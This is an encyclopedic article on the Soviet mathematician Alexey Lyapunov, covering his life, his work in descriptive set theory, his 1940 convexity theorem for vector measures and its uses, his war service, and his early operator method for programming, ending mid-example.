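# Alexey Lyapunov: from descriptive set theory to Soviet cybernetics

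## Lyapunov's life in outline and his training under Luzin

Alexey Andreevich Lyapunov (8 October 1911 – 23 June 1973) was a Soviet mathematician. Until the early 1950s he worked mainly on descriptive set theory, which studies sets of numbers or points by the operations used to build them from simple sets. He then turned to computer programming and to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living organisms, and colleagues came to call him the father of Soviet cybernetics. Lyapunov functions and Lyapunov exponents are named after an older relative, Aleksandr Lyapunov (1857–1918), who is known for stability theory.

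The main record of his life is a centenary volume, Lyapunova, Fedotov and Fet (2011), *Алексей Андреевич Ляпунов*. The first of its editors is his daughter Natalia, and the book is plainly an act of homage. But it also prints the autobiographies that he wrote between 1939 and 1960, with the lists of relatives, posts and penalties that Soviet employers expected. Together with a biographical essay by six authors, they give this career:

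| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 1930–1934 | Laboratory assistant, then junior researcher, at two Moscow institutes of geophysics |
| 1934–1936 | Mathematician in the biophysics department of the All-Union Institute of Experimental Medicine |
| 1934–1937 | Junior researcher at the Steklov Institute, the mathematical institute of the USSR Academy of Sciences |
| 1939–1942 | Senior researcher at the Steklov Institute |
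| 1942–1945 | Army service, at the front from October 1943 as an artillery survey officer |
| 1945–1952 | Teacher at the Dzerzhinsky Artillery Academy in Moscow |
| 1949–1951 | Senior researcher at the Academy of Sciences' Geophysical Institute |
| 1951–1961 | Steklov Institute again, from 1953 in its new Division of Applied Mathematics |
| from 1952 | Professor at Moscow University |
| from 1959 | Head of a laboratory in a military unit |
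| from 1961 | Novosibirsk, where he led work on cybernetics; corresponding member of the Academy from 1964 |

### One year at university

Lyapunov studied with Nikolai Luzin and Pyotr Novikov only after Moscow University had expelled him. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Aleksei Andreevich Lyapunov* correctly lists both men as his advisers. Short reference entries tend to give Moscow University as his education, which can wrongly suggest that he took the usual path from lectures to thesis there.

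He entered the physics and mathematics faculty in 1928. The following account comes from his daughter, who heard it from him. Towards the end of his first year, student activists collected signatures for the demolition of a list of Moscow churches. Lyapunov refused to sign, saying that the churches were part of the nation's culture. Someone asked whether he also believed in God, and in the heat of the argument he said that he did. He spent the summer at a military camp and did not return for his second year. The university then expelled him, officially because he had not taken the winter examinations.

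Lyapunov gave a different account in his own papers. In the longer of two accounts from 1939, he wrote that the university had dismissed him in spring 1930 for poor progress. In the shorter one he wrote only that he left in the winter of 1929–30, and in his autobiographies of 1942, 1949, 1950, 1953 and 1960 only that he did not finish. He did not mention churches in any of them, which is unsurprising in documents of that kind. The story of the petition therefore rests on family memory. The biographical essay repeats it and dates the expulsion to the end of 1929, but his daughter co-wrote the essay, so it is not independent evidence.

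In a memoir of the physicist Pyotr Lazarev, Lyapunov recalled that he had suffered a concussion in the autumn of 1929. Lazarev measured the sensitivity of Lyapunov's nervous system, found it less than half the norm for his age, and kept him from work for several months. The concussion alone could explain missed examinations, but the quarrel may well have played a part too.

Lazarev, a founder of biophysics and geophysics in Russia, had been a close friend of Lyapunov's father, who died in 1923. In spring 1928, while Lyapunov was still at school, Lazarev gave him a research problem. The geophysicist Alfred Wegener had made artificial craters in powder to show that meteorites could have formed the Moon's craters, but lunar craters are much wider relative to their depth than his were. Lyapunov was to test whether a surface that behaved partly like a liquid would let a crater's rim spread outwards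 like a wave. He could not make the experiment work, failed again with a model of ocean currents, and later wrote that "no experimenter came of me."

In 1930 he became a laboratory assistant in the seismic laboratory of the State Geophysical Institute, under Lazarev and the geophysicist Grigory Gamburtsev. A school friend, L. S. Veitsman, recalled that Lazarev lectured on physics and Gamburtsev on mathematics to a group of five young people there. These lectures were the closest Lyapunov came to a university course, and they ended when Lazarev was arrested in 1931. In 1932 Lyapunov moved with the laboratory to an oil-prospecting institute, where he gradually turned from experiments to the theory of calculating instruments.

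Early in 1932 Lyapunov also began to study mathematics on his own under Luzin's general guidance. Luzin (1883–1950) had trained many of the leading Soviet mathematicians of that generation in a Moscow seminar that its members called Luzitania. His students there included Pavel Alexandrov, Andrei Kolmogorov, Mikhail Lavrentiev and Novikov, according to *Nikolai N. Luzin*, a biography from the Institute of Control Sciences, where Luzin later worked. Lyapunov got his first result in set theory in 1934 and joined the Steklov Institute that autumn. Novikov, who was ten years older, took over his direct supervision in 1935. By then Novikov was still working in set theory, though most of Luzin's pupils had left it for other parts of mathematics.

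Lyapunov's formal qualifications came last. He passed the university and postgraduate examinations as an external student, and on 22 March 1939 he defended a thesis at Moscow University for the candidate's degree, which is roughly equivalent to a Western doctorate.

### Descriptive set theory

Borel sets are the sets that can be built from intervals on a line by repeatedly taking countable unions, countable intersections and complements. The rational numbers form a Borel set because they are a countable union of single points, and so do the irrationals, as the complement of the rationals. Borel sets are classified by how many rounds of construction they need, and this number can be transfinite. Natural examples soon become hard to find as the classes get higher. René Baire's example in the third class was the set of numbers whose continued fractions have terms that grow without bound. Luzin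 urged his pupils to find an arithmetical example in the fourth, and Lyudmila Keldysh found one, the set of numbers in whose continued fractions infinitely many different values each recur infinitely often.

In 1916 Alexandrov, then one of Luzin's students, proved that every uncountable Borel set has as many points as the whole line. For the proof he devised a new construction, the A-operation. Take a set $U_{n_1 \ldots n_k}$ for every finite string of natural numbers. Each infinite sequence $n_1, n_2, n_3, \ldots$ has the beginnings $n_1$, then $n_1 n_2$, then $n_1 n_2 n_3$, and so on. Intersect the sets that belong to these beginnings, and then unite the results for all infinite sequences:

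$$A\{U\} = \bigcup_{(n_1, n_2, \ldots)} \; \bigcap_{k} U_{n_1 \ldots n_k}$$

The A-operation takes a union of countable intersections, one for each infinite sequence. There are uncountably many such sequences, so the operation can produce sets that are not Borel. Mikhail Suslin, another of Luzin's students, proved in 1917 that it does. The sets it produces from simple sets, called analytic sets or A-sets, form a strictly wider class than the Borel sets.

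A-sets on the line can also be defined more visually, as the shadows, or projections, that Borel sets in the plane cast on the horizontal axis. A point $x$ lies in the shadow when there exists a $y$ with $(x, y)$ in the plane set, so projection corresponds to the logical phrase "there exists". The complement of an A-set is called a CA-set.

Luzin's school put several questions to such classes, and three of them matter for Lyapunov.

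Luzin proved that any two disjoint A-sets can be enclosed in two disjoint Borel sets. This implies Suslin's theorem that if a set and its complement are both A-sets, then both are Borel. The set and its complement together fill the line, so the disjoint Borel sets enclosing them must be equal to them.

A second separation theorem illustrates the main tool of the subject. Luzin used a device called a sieve to assign every point an index for a given A-set. Points outside the set have a countable ordinal as their index, a number from the sequence that extends counting beyond the finite numbers. Points inside have the index Ω, a symbol defined to be larger than all of these ordinals. By Novikov's comparison principle, the points where one such index is smaller than another form a CA-set. When the common part of two overlapping A-sets is removed, the first set's index is Ω on what remains of that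 set, and the second set's index is smaller there. The order is reversed on what remains of the second set. No point can satisfy both conditions, so the two remaining pieces lie in disjoint CA-sets.

**Measurability.** A set is measurable if it has a well-defined length, area or volume, possibly zero or infinite. All A-sets are measurable, and therefore so are all CA-sets. Luzin suspected that the mathematics of his day could not decide whether projections of CA-sets from the plane, and the further projective sets produced by repeated projection and complement, are always measurable. He was largely right, since the usual axioms are consistent with the existence of a non-measurable projection of a CA-set, a result that Kurt Gödel announced and Novikov proved in print in 1951.

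The equation $y^2 = x$ has two solutions for every positive $x$. Uniformizing it means choosing one value of $y$ for each $x$ that has any, such as the non-negative root. In the plane, this means keeping one point of the parabola on each vertical line that meets it. A formula makes the choice here, but for a complicated set there may be no formula, and the question becomes how complicated the set of chosen points has to be. Henri Lebesgue believed in 1905 that an equation given by a Borel function always had a Borel solution $y = f(x)$. In 1927 Novikov found that this fails in general but holds when each $x$ has at most countably many values of $y$, as with the parabola.

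### What Lyapunov proved

Novikov had extended separation from two sets to infinitely many. If a sequence of A-sets has no point common to all of them, then each A-set can be enclosed in a Borel set so that the Borel sets have no common point either. In a 1936 paper, Lyapunov studied what happens when another operation replaces the intersection. He showed that A-sets keep this multiple separability for the limit of a sequence of sets. CA-sets do not have it for the upper limit, which is the set of points that lie in infinitely many members of the sequence. In 1939 he used Novikov's comparison of indices to prove the corresponding theorems for the A-operation itself.

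From 1946 Lyapunov extended his work to the δs-operations, a very broad family that Kolmogorov had defined in 1928. Each operation is determined by a collection of infinite lists of natural numbers. Applied to sets $E_1, E_2, \ldots$, it takes the intersection of the sets whose numbers are on each list, then the union of all these intersections. Countable union, countable intersection and the A-operation are special cases. Lyapunov proved general theorems on multiple separability for δs-operations, and according to the biographical essay in Lyapunova and colleagues, every known theorem of this type follows from them.

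Lyapunov's candidate's thesis dealt with the uniformization of CA-sets. In 1937 the Japanese mathematician Motokiti Kondô published the central theorem on this subject, that every CA-set in the plane has a uniformizing set that is also a CA-set. Lyapunov's article, under almost the same French title, came out in 1938. Math-Net.Ru's list of his papers, *Lyapunov, Aleksei Andreevich*, also shows a five-page correction from 1939, as long as the article itself.

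He added a study of the sets obtained by projecting only uniform CA-sets, those that meet each vertical line at most once. He called these projections $A'_2$-sets, took their complements, projected the uniform sets among those complements, and continued in this way to define the classes $A'_n$. He called a set a $B'_n$-set if both it and its complement belong to $A'_n$, and he proved that countable unions and intersections of $B'_n$-sets are also $B'_n$-sets. By Kondô's theorem, every CA-set contains a uniform CA-set with the same projection, so the $A'_2$-sets are the projections of all CA-sets. The new classes can therefore differ from the ordinary projective classes only from $n = 3$ onward.

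Lyapunov's largest project in descriptive set theory was his work on R-sets. The projective sets cannot all be proved measurable, which raises the question of how wide a class of measurable sets one can build. Kolmogorov had found a process that turns any δs-operation into a more powerful one, called an R-operation. Applied to countable union, the process produces the A-operation, and it can then be applied again. Lyapunov studied the resulting R-sets through transfinitely many classes. This work was the core of his doctoral thesis, *On Operations that Lead to Measurable Sets*, which he defended at the Steklov Institute on 1 December 1949. The 1953 monograph *R-sets* set out the theory systematically in 66 pages, and three further papers on the classification, separation and degeneracy of R-sets appeared in the same year.

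Lyapunov started mostly from other people's ideas. The δs-operations and the way to strengthen them came from Kolmogorov. Multiple separability and the comparison of indices came from Novikov, who went on to obtain results about the limits of set theory itself that Lyapunov's work does not match. Lyapunov generalized their particular theorems and explored an area that Kolmogorov had only begun to study. He later approached programs in the same way, describing a complicated object by simple blocks and the rules that join them.

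### The campaign against Luzin and the dismissal of 1937

Between Lyapunov's first papers and his thesis, the school nearly lost its founder, Luzin. In 1936 Ernst Kolman, a Marxist philosopher who headed the science department of the Moscow Party committee, began a campaign against him. (In 1955 Kolman published one of the first Soviet articles in favour of cybernetics.) *Pravda* ran a series of articles that accused Luzin of deliberately harming Soviet mathematics and called him an enemy in a Soviet mask. According to the Institute of Control Sciences, its editor, Lev Mekhlis, acted with Stalin's personal permission. The Academy set up a commission under its vice-president, Gleb Krzhizhanovsky, and many of Luzin's pupils turned against him.

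The Academy's presidium upheld all the accusations against Luzin but only warned him that it would expel him unless he changed his conduct. The decision was unexpectedly mild. According to the institute's biography, it was presumably made on Stalin's instructions. Luzin still had no work until the Academy's Institute of Automation and Remote Control hired him in 1939.

Lyapunov was a 24-year-old junior researcher at the time, and he has no part in the institute's account of the hearings. His admiring essay on Luzin must have been written after 1936, the date given by his daughter, who connects it with the case. It cites Gödel's proof that the continuum hypothesis is consistent, which Lyapunov elsewhere dates to 1937, and it counts the mathematician Ivan Privalov, who died in 1941, among the dead. The essay therefore doesn't show where he stood during the case. There is firmer evidence of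 his loyalty from 1950, when Luzin died. Lyapunov served as secretary of the funeral commission and wrote the obituary for *Izvestia*, which does not mention the affair.

Luzin's department of functions of a real variable at the Steklov Institute outlasted the hearings by more than a year. The institute closed it in October 1937 and dismissed Lyapunov, citing "staff reductions". In 1939 he gave the department's closure as the reason. His autobiographies from 1949 on mention only a one-year break in employment and give no cause. The biographical essay also attributes his troubles in these years to his noble descent and his convictions, and he had other things to declare, including an aunt who had left Russia with the Whites. None of this proves that anyone singled him out. The closure is enough to explain his dismissal, and the campaign against Luzin is the most likely explanation for the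 closure, though Lyapunov's autobiographies never connect the two.

For a year he could find no permanent post. He had a wife and three daughters, and he lived on occasional lectures at a teachers' institute in Kalinin, private lessons and commissioned translations. In October 1938 the Steklov Institute contracted him to write a monograph on descriptive set theory. In 1939, the year of his thesis, the institute rehired him as a senior researcher. That year he also began to teach analysis at the Liebknecht Pedagogical Institute, where he and Novikov supervised students together.

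## The 1940 theorem on vector measures

In 1940, a year after his candidate's thesis, Lyapunov published "On completely additive vector-functions", a 14-page paper outside descriptive set theory. What he called completely additive vector-functions are now called vector measures. A measure assigns each measurable set a number, such as its length, weight or probability, and the number for a union of countably many disjoint sets is the sum of their numbers. A vector measure assigns each set a list of numbers, one from each of several measures.

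Let $\mu_1, \ldots, \mu_n$ be finite measures on the same space $X$. Their range is the set of all the lists they produce:

$$R = \{(\mu_1(E), \ldots, \mu_n(E)) : E \text{ a measurable subset of } X\}$$

Lyapunov proved that if all $n$ measures are atomless, then $R$ is convex and compact. A measure is atomless if every set of non-zero measure splits into two parts of non-zero measure. A set of points is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A set in $n$-dimensional space is compact if it is bounded and contains all its boundary points. *Lyapunov's Theorem* (Loeb and Rashid, 2018) states the same result for measures that can also take negative values.

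The theorem is easy to believe for a single measure, because an atomless measure takes every value between zero and its total. The hard part is finding one set that gives several measures their target values at once.

### A cake for two

Take $X = [0,1]$. Let $\mu_1(E)$ be the length of $E$, and let $\mu_2(E)$ be the integral of $2x$ over $E$, which gives more weight to points near 1. Among all sets of length $t$, the interval $[0,t]$ has the smallest second value, $t^2$. The interval $[1-t,1]$ has the largest, $1-(1-t)^2 = 2t-t^2$. An interval $[a,a+t]$ has the second value $t^2+2at$, which passes through everything in between as $a$ slides from 0 to $1-t$. The range is therefore

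$$R = \{(t,s) : 0 \le t \le 1,\; t^2 \le s \le 2t - t^2\},$$

a lens between two parabolas that meet at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. It bulges outwards on both sides and includes its edges, so it is convex and compact.

The interval $[0,1]$ can be pictured as a cake. One person values all parts equally, and the other prefers the right-hand end. The piece $[1/4, 3/4]$ has length $1/2$, and its value to the second person is $9/16 - 1/16 = 1/2$, so it is worth exactly half the cake to both. For a hundred people with atomless valuations, there may be no such interval, but there is still a piece worth exactly half to everyone. This is because the range contains the points given by the empty piece and the whole cake, so by convexity it also contains their midpoint.

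The 1940 paper also described the range in more detail, as the mathematician A. N. Lyapunov explains in a chapter of Lyapunova and colleagues. The range is symmetric about its centre, because the values of a set and its complement add up to the value of the whole space. All its faces are also centrally symmetric, so an octahedron, which has triangular faces, cannot be the range of three atomless measures. An extreme point of the range is one that is not the midpoint of two other points in the range. Alexey Lyapunov showed that each extreme point comes from just one set, if sets that differ only by measure zero count as the same. Every other point comes from a continuum of sets. In the cake example, $(t,t^2)$ comes only from $[0,t]$, while $(1/2,1/2)$ comes from $[a, a+1/4] \cup [3/4-a, 1-a]$ for every $a$ between 0 and $1/4$.

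### What atoms do

Suppose a measure puts mass 1 on a single point and none elsewhere. A set then has measure 1 if it contains the point and 0 otherwise. The range is $\{0,1\}$, which is not convex because $1/2$ is missing. Dai and Feinberg (2011), in *Extension of Lyapunov's Convexity Theorem to Subranges*, give an example with three points of mass 0.1, 0.55 and 0.35, where the range is the eight numbers 0, 0.1, 0.35, 0.45, 0.55, 0.65, 0.9 and 1.

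Such ranges are still compact. The first theorem of Lyapunov's paper is that the range is closed even when there are atoms, though Tardella (1990), in *A New Proof of the Lyapunov Convexity Theorem*, credits Paul Halmos with showing this in 1948.

A measure with atoms can still have a convex range. For example, point masses of $1/2$, $1/4$, $1/8$ and so on produce every number from 0 to 1, since every such number has a binary expansion. But the range over the first point alone is $\{0, 1/2\}$, which is not convex. Tardella shows that, in general, a vector measure is atomless exactly when its range over every measurable part of the space is convex.

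### The proof by extreme points

The best-known short proof comes from a two-page paper that Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1966. The proof first allows sets to contain fractions of points, then shows that the fractions can be eliminated.

1. Let $W$ be the set of all measurable functions $f$ on $X$ with $0 \le f \le 1$. Here $f(x)$ is the share of the point $x$ that one takes. A set $E$ corresponds to its indicator $1_E$, which is 1 on $E$ and 0 elsewhere. Define $T(f) = (\int f\,d\mu_1, \ldots, \int f\,d\mu_n)$, so that $T(1_E)$ is the list of values of $E$.
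2. $W$ is convex and $T$ is linear, so $T(W)$ is convex. $W$ is also compact in the weak\* topology, in which functions are close if their integrals against fixed integrable functions are close. $T$ is continuous in this topology, so $T(W)$ is compact. It remains to show that every point of $T(W)$ already comes from a set.
3. Fix a point $p$ of $T(W)$, and let $F$ be the set of all $f$ in $W$ with $T(f) = p$. $F$ is convex, compact and not empty, so it has an extreme point $g$. Border (2019), in *Extreme sets*, proves this existence result on the way to the Krein–Milman theorem, by which a compact convex set is the closed convex hull of its extreme points.
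4. Suppose $g$ is not an indicator. Then for some $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a set $A$ of non-zero measure on which $g$ lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. Because the measures are atomless, $A$ splits into $n+1$ parts $A_1, \ldots, A_{n+1}$ of non-zero measure. Their values are $n+1$ vectors in $n$-dimensional space, so some combination of them with coefficients $c_j$, not all zero, adds up to zero. Scale the coefficients so that none exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, and let $h$ equal $c_j$ on $A_j$ and 0 elsewhere. Then $T(h) = 0$, so $g+h$ and $g-h$ both belong to $F$, and $g$ is their midpoint. This contradicts the choice of $g$. Hence $g$ is the indicator of a set, and the values of that set are $p$.

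The cake illustrates the last step. Taking half of every crumb, $f = 1/2$, gives the point $(1/2,1/2)$. The three successive thirds of the cake have values $(1/3,1/9)$, $(1/3,3/9)$ and $(1/3,5/9)$, and the first and third add up to twice the second. Raising the share to $3/4$ on the outer thirds and lowering it to 0 on the middle third therefore leaves both total values unchanged. So does the opposite change, to $1/4$ on the outer thirds and 1 on the middle third. The constant function $1/2$ is the midpoint of these two functions, so it is not extreme.

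Lyapunov can hardly have argued this way, since Mark Krein and David Milman published their theorem only in 1940, the year of his paper. Halmos found a simpler proof in 1948, and others followed, including Artstein's 1990 paper *Yet another proof of the Lyapunov convexity theorem*. Tardella's proof, from the same year, uses no functional analysis. It divides the space into $2n$ pieces of equal measure and uses a result of convex geometry, the Shapley–Folkman theorem, to show that fractions are needed on at most $n$ of them. Repeating the step on those pieces halves the unsettled part each time, so its measure tends to zero.

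### Infinitely many dimensions

The count in step 4 needs more parts than there are measures, which is impossible with infinitely many measures. In 1946 Lyapunov showed that the theorem itself also fails in that case. He constructed an atomless measure whose range is not convex. Its values are infinite sequences in $\ell_1$, the space of sequences whose absolute values have a finite sum.

A simpler example uses $L^1[0,1]$, the space of integrable functions on the interval, where the distance between $f$ and $g$ is $\int |f-g|$. Let the value of a set $E$ be its indicator $1_E$. The empty set then has the constant 0 as its value, and the whole interval has the constant 1. Their midpoint, the constant $1/2$, lies at distance $1/2$ from every indicator, so neither the range nor its closure is convex. The range is not compact either, because it contains an infinite sequence of indicators that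 are all $1/2$ apart. The $k$-th is the indicator of the set of numbers whose $k$-th binary digit is 1.

*Lyapunov theorem for q-concave Banach spaces* (Novikova, 2018) cites the result that every infinite-dimensional Banach space (a complete space in which vectors have lengths) admits an atomless measure with a non-convex range. But Vladimir Kadets and Gideon Schechtman proved in 1992 that in $\ell_1$ and some other sequence spaces, the range of an atomless measure becomes convex once its limit points are added. The range in Lyapunov's 1946 example therefore comes arbitrarily close to every point it would need to be convex. Novikova extended the 1992 result to a wider class of spaces, but it fails in the Hilbert space $\ell_2$.

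Helmes (1974), in *The range of a vector-valued measure*, gave a short proof that the weak closure of the range is always convex. Weak closeness requires near agreement on only finitely many linear measurements at a time, and Lyapunov's original theorem covers that case. In the $L^1$ example, the binary-digit sets form ever finer stripes, and their indicators converge weakly to $1/2$.

One can also put the condition on the underlying space. A measure space is saturated if, on every part of non-zero measure, no countable family of integrable functions approximates all the others. The unit interval with ordinary length is not saturated. According to *Fuzzy Core Equivalence in Large Economies* (2021), M. Ali Khan and Nobusumi Sagara proved in 2013 that if the underlying space is saturated, a measure with values in any separable Banach space has a convex and weakly compact range, provided that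 it vanishes wherever the underlying measure does. If the Banach space is infinite-dimensional, saturation is also necessary for this to hold for all such measures.

The newest extension, Chongdar's *Integration Theory for Completely positive Instruments* (2026), concerns instruments, which describe both the probabilities of a quantum measurement's outcomes and its effect on the system. Chongdar keeps the extreme-point proof but replaces the dimension count with the assumption that, on every set of non-zero measure, some non-zero function has integral zero. An atomless instrument that satisfies this assumption has a convex and compact range.

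Chongdar's converse claim, that a convex range implies the assumption, is false as stated. A counterexample uses infinitely many copies of $[0,1]$ and assigns a set with part $A_k$ in the $k$-th copy the value $\frac12 1_{A_1} + \frac14 1_{A_2} + \frac18 1_{A_3} + \cdots$. Multiplication by these functions defines an atomless instrument. By binary expansion, its values are all the measurable functions between 0 and 1, which form a convex set. The assumption fails, however, because on the first copy alone only the zero function has integral zero. The converse holds if the range over every part of the space is convex, which is the condition in Tardella's proposition.

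### Decisions, controls and markets

Many uses of the theorem replace a mixture of options with a deterministic choice among them. In 1950 and 1951 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz did this for statistical decisions. A statistician observes $x$, which follows one of several possible distributions, and picks one of finitely many actions, perhaps by drawing lots. They proved that if the distributions are atomless, any rule that uses lots can be replaced by one that doesn't and that takes each action with the same probability as before under every distribution. Suppose that $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ under one hypothesis and has density $2x$ under another. Instead of tossing a coin, the statistician can accept when $x$ lies in $[1/4,3/4]$, which has probability $1/2$ under both hypotheses. Dai and Feinberg note that the result extends to countably many actions but can fail for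 a continuum of them.

In control theory the mixture is an intermediate setting of a control. Mazzola and Nguyen, in *Lyapunov's theorem via Baire category*, give the form of the theorem that applies. Suppose one combines vector functions $f_1, \ldots, f_m$ with weights $\theta_i(x)$ that add up to 1 at each $x$. Then the domain splits into sets $E_1, \ldots, E_m$ such that using $f_i$ alone on $E_i$ gives the same total:

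$$\sum_{i} \int_{E_i} f_i\,dx = \sum_{i} \int \theta_i f_i\,dx$$

This leads to the bang-bang principle: if a linear system can reach a state in the shortest possible time, it can do so with controls that are always at their extremes. For example, suppose a cart on a frictionless track has a motor that can push either way. If the motor stays off for one minute, the cart ends at a certain place with a certain speed. The cart ends at the same place with the same speed if the motor instead pushes forwards at full force in the first and last quarters of the minute and backwards at full force in between.

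Robert Aumann brought atomless measures into economics in 1964 with a model of a market with a continuum of traders, none of whom can affect the market alone. The core of such a market consists of the allocations that no group can improve on by trading only among themselves. Under natural conditions, the core coincides with the allocations that market prices can produce. The proof relies on a convex set, because a plane can separate such a set from a point outside it, and the plane's coefficients serve as prices. The trades that one person would welcome need not form a convex set, but summing these sets over an atomless population produces one. With infinitely many goods, Lyapunov's original theorem no longer suffices, and *Fuzzy Core Equivalence in Large Economies* uses saturation instead.

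### Lyapunov's return to the theorem

Lyapunov returned to the subject in two 1964 papers in *Problemy kibernetiki*. In one, he solved the statistician Jerzy Neyman's problem of finding the set $E$ that maximizes $\mu_n(E)$ when the other measures of $E$ have prescribed values. A maximizing set exists whenever some set has the prescribed values. If the measures have densities $f_i$, it contains the points where $f_n > c_1 f_1 + \cdots + c_{n-1} f_{n-1}$ for suitable constants and excludes those where the inequality is reversed. Where the two sides are equal, it includes just enough points to give the prescribed values. In the cake example, this rule gives the right-hand intervals $[1-t,1]$.

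The other paper dealt with several sets at once and ended with problems of optimal division. If $n$ people divide a cake into $E_1, \ldots, E_n$, the possible lists of what each gets, $(\mu_1(E_1), \ldots, \mu_n(E_n))$, form a closed set, which is convex when the measures are atomless. Some division therefore makes the smallest share as large as possible. For the two people above, this means cutting at about 0.618 and giving the right-hand piece to the person who prefers that end. Each then gets about 62 per cent of the cake by their own valuation. Work by Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz in 1951 already implied convexity for divisions of this kind. Lyapunov extended the result to other relations between the sets, for example that their pairwise overlaps cover the whole space. *Duality Theorems and Vector Measures in Optimal Transportation Theory* (2025) applies the convexity result for several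 sets to the transport of goods or mass at least cost.

In 1968 Lyapunov told his daughter that this work was the most interesting and important he had done. He thought that mathematicians undervalued it and would need it in 20 or 30 years. There was already demand for it abroad, as the work of Aumann and of Dvoretzky and his colleagues shows. Recognition took longer in the Soviet Union. When three colleagues surveyed his mathematics for a posthumous volume in the late 1970s, they wrote almost nothing about the theorem, saying that they were not specialists in that field. His nephew, the mathematician Askold Khovansky, wrote the missing paragraph.

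## From artillery to a theory of programming

### War service

In the autumn of 1941 Lyapunov dug trenches near Maloyaroslavets, south-west of Moscow, and then left for Kazan with the rest of the Steklov Institute. Academy staff with a higher degree were exempt from military service, but he gave up his exemption because, as he later recalled, three of his younger brothers were at the front. In his 1942 autobiography, however, he wrote that one brother was a regimental doctor, another lay wounded in a Kazan hospital, and the third was about to enter a cavalry school.

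Lyapunov joined the army in March 1942 and took a six-month course at an infantry school in Vladimir. He then spent about a year in reserve units and in hospital, where he nearly died of typhus. From October 1943 he led a topographic platoon in an artillery regiment, and he fought in southern Ukraine, the Crimea, the Baltic region and East Prussia. He had already received basic training in artillery and topography at the university in 1928–29, and when the war began he read a course on artillery firing.

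The platoon fixed the guns' positions on the map and gave each battery an exact reference direction so that its crews could shell targets they could not see. At a range of six kilometres, a one-degree error in that direction moves the shells about 100 metres to one side.

According to the biographical essay in Lyapunova and colleagues, he did this especially well during an offensive near Kursk, where iron ore deflects the compass. He corrected for the deflection, the bombardment succeeded, and from then on his commanders had him survey for the whole regiment before large attacks. The dates do not fit, however, because the battle of Kursk lasted from 5 July to 23 August 1943. By his own account, Lyapunov spent July to September teaching officers in a training battery, and by the time he reached the front, it had moved far from Kursk. He may have made such a correction elsewhere, since the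 iron ores of southern Ukraine also cause magnetic anomalies. Kursk may have been added to the story later, because his father had worked for the commission that studied the anomaly there.

### The theory of firing

In April 1945 the army recalled Lyapunov from the outskirts of Königsberg to teach at the Dzerzhinsky Artillery Academy in Moscow. He left the army in January 1946 but stayed at the academy as a senior teacher of mathematics. He created a new course there on the theory of firing, based on probability theory and mathematical statistics.

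Shells from the same gun land in different places even if the crew changes nothing between shots. The theory of firing provides methods for calculating the chance of hitting a target, the number of rounds needed, and the best way to distribute and correct the fire. If each round independently has a 10 per cent chance of hitting, the chance of at least one hit in ten rounds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent.

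In practice, rounds share some of their errors. Suppose that half the time the survey is so inaccurate that no round can hit, and otherwise each round has a 20 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent per round, but the chance of at least one hit in ten rounds falls to $\frac12(1 - 0.8^{10})$, or about 45 per cent. Firing more rounds at the same aiming point cannot raise it above 50 per cent, so it may be better to spread the fire deliberately.

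Kolmogorov and others had already worked on such problems during the war. Lyapunov published several papers on them that grew out of his thinking at the front, but the biographical essay does not single out any of the results. His teaching probably mattered more. The essay's list of his pupils at the academy includes three officers who became important in Soviet computing: Anatoly Kitov, who founded the first military computing centre, Nikolai Buslenko, who worked on the simulation of complex systems, and Igor Poletaev, who wrote an early Soviet book on cybernetics.

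Ballistics led naturally to computers, because finding the path of a shell or rocket takes many repetitive calculations. Kitov graduated in 1950 and wrote a dissertation in 1952 on programming such problems. Mironov, a programmer who served under Kitov, describes it in the memoir *Anatoly Ivanovich Kitov* as the first Soviet dissertation on programming for military purposes.

### The move to computers

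Lyapunov became a professor at Moscow University in the autumn of 1952 and left the Artillery Academy that winter. In the 1952–53 academic year he taught a programming course to students of computational mathematics. He set out the operator method in the course but published the method only in 1957 and 1958. In 1953 the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh, the brother of Lyudmila Keldysh from Luzin's school, invited him to the Steklov Institute's new Division of Applied Mathematics. Lyapunov also started a programming seminar at the university that year.

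He also worked at Kitov's computing centre. In his 1960 autobiography he wrote that he had headed a laboratory in military unit 01168 since September 1959. This was the cover number for Computing Centre No. 1, which the Ministry of Defence set up in May 1954 (Kitov and Prikhodko, 2014, *The 60th Anniversary of Computing Center Number 1 of the USSR Ministry*). The centre had a Strela, the first computer that the Soviet Union produced in series, which performed about 2,000 operations a second and took up more than 400 square metres.

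Lyapunov's role there before 1959 is less certain. Mironov counts him among the centre's leading scientists and recalls that he taught its programmers a course on set theory in the early years. Mironov also writes that Kitov invited several well-known scientists "for permanent or part-time work", but does not say which applied to Lyapunov. Lyapunov himself mentioned no post there before 1959, and his main job was at the Steklov Institute. He was most likely a part-time teacher and adviser until he took over the laboratory.

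### The operator method

Programmers in the early 1950s wrote every instruction by hand, including the numbers of the memory cells that the instruction used. A finished program was a long column of digits, and its plan was hard to see. Mathematicians already had exact ways to describe algorithms, such as Turing machines, but these break a calculation into such small steps that the description of even a simple practical task becomes unreadable. Lyapunov argued that the basic blocks should be large, and that the programmer should choose them to suit the type of problem. He called these blocks operators, and logical conditions determine the order in which the machine carries them out.

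Suppose a machine must add the numbers 4, 7 and 9, stored in cells 101, 102 and 103, and put the sum in cell 200. The method has four steps.

1. **Write the scheme of calculation.** This describes the mathematics without reference to a machine. Let $A_0$ set the sum to zero, and let $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ add the first, second and third number to it. The scheme is $A_0A_1A_2A_3$, which one reads from left to right.

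2. **Add the control operators.** The three additions differ only in the cell from which they take a number. A single instruction $A$ can do all of them if the program changes the address inside it. The control operator $F$ raises this address by 1. Another control operator, $O$, sets it to 101 at the start, so that the program can run more than once. The program must also know when to stop, which requires a logical condition $p$: "the address in $A$ is now 104".

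3. **Write the logical scheme.** With $S$ for "stop", it is

$$A_0\; O\; \downarrow^{1} A\; F\; p\uparrow^{1}\; S$$

If $p$ is true, the machine continues to the right. If $p$ is false, it jumps to the downward arrow with the same number.

4. **Translate the scheme into machine code.** Only at this step does the programmer need the instruction set of a particular computer. On a simple imaginary machine, the program could look like this:

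| Cell | Instruction | Block |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Put 0 in cell 200 | $A_0$ |
| 11 | Copy cell 50 into cell 12 | $O$ |
| 12 | Add cells 101 and 200, and put the result in cell 200 | $A$ |
| 13 | Add 1 to the first address in cell 12 | $F$ |
| 14 | If that address is not 104, go to cell 12 | $p$ |
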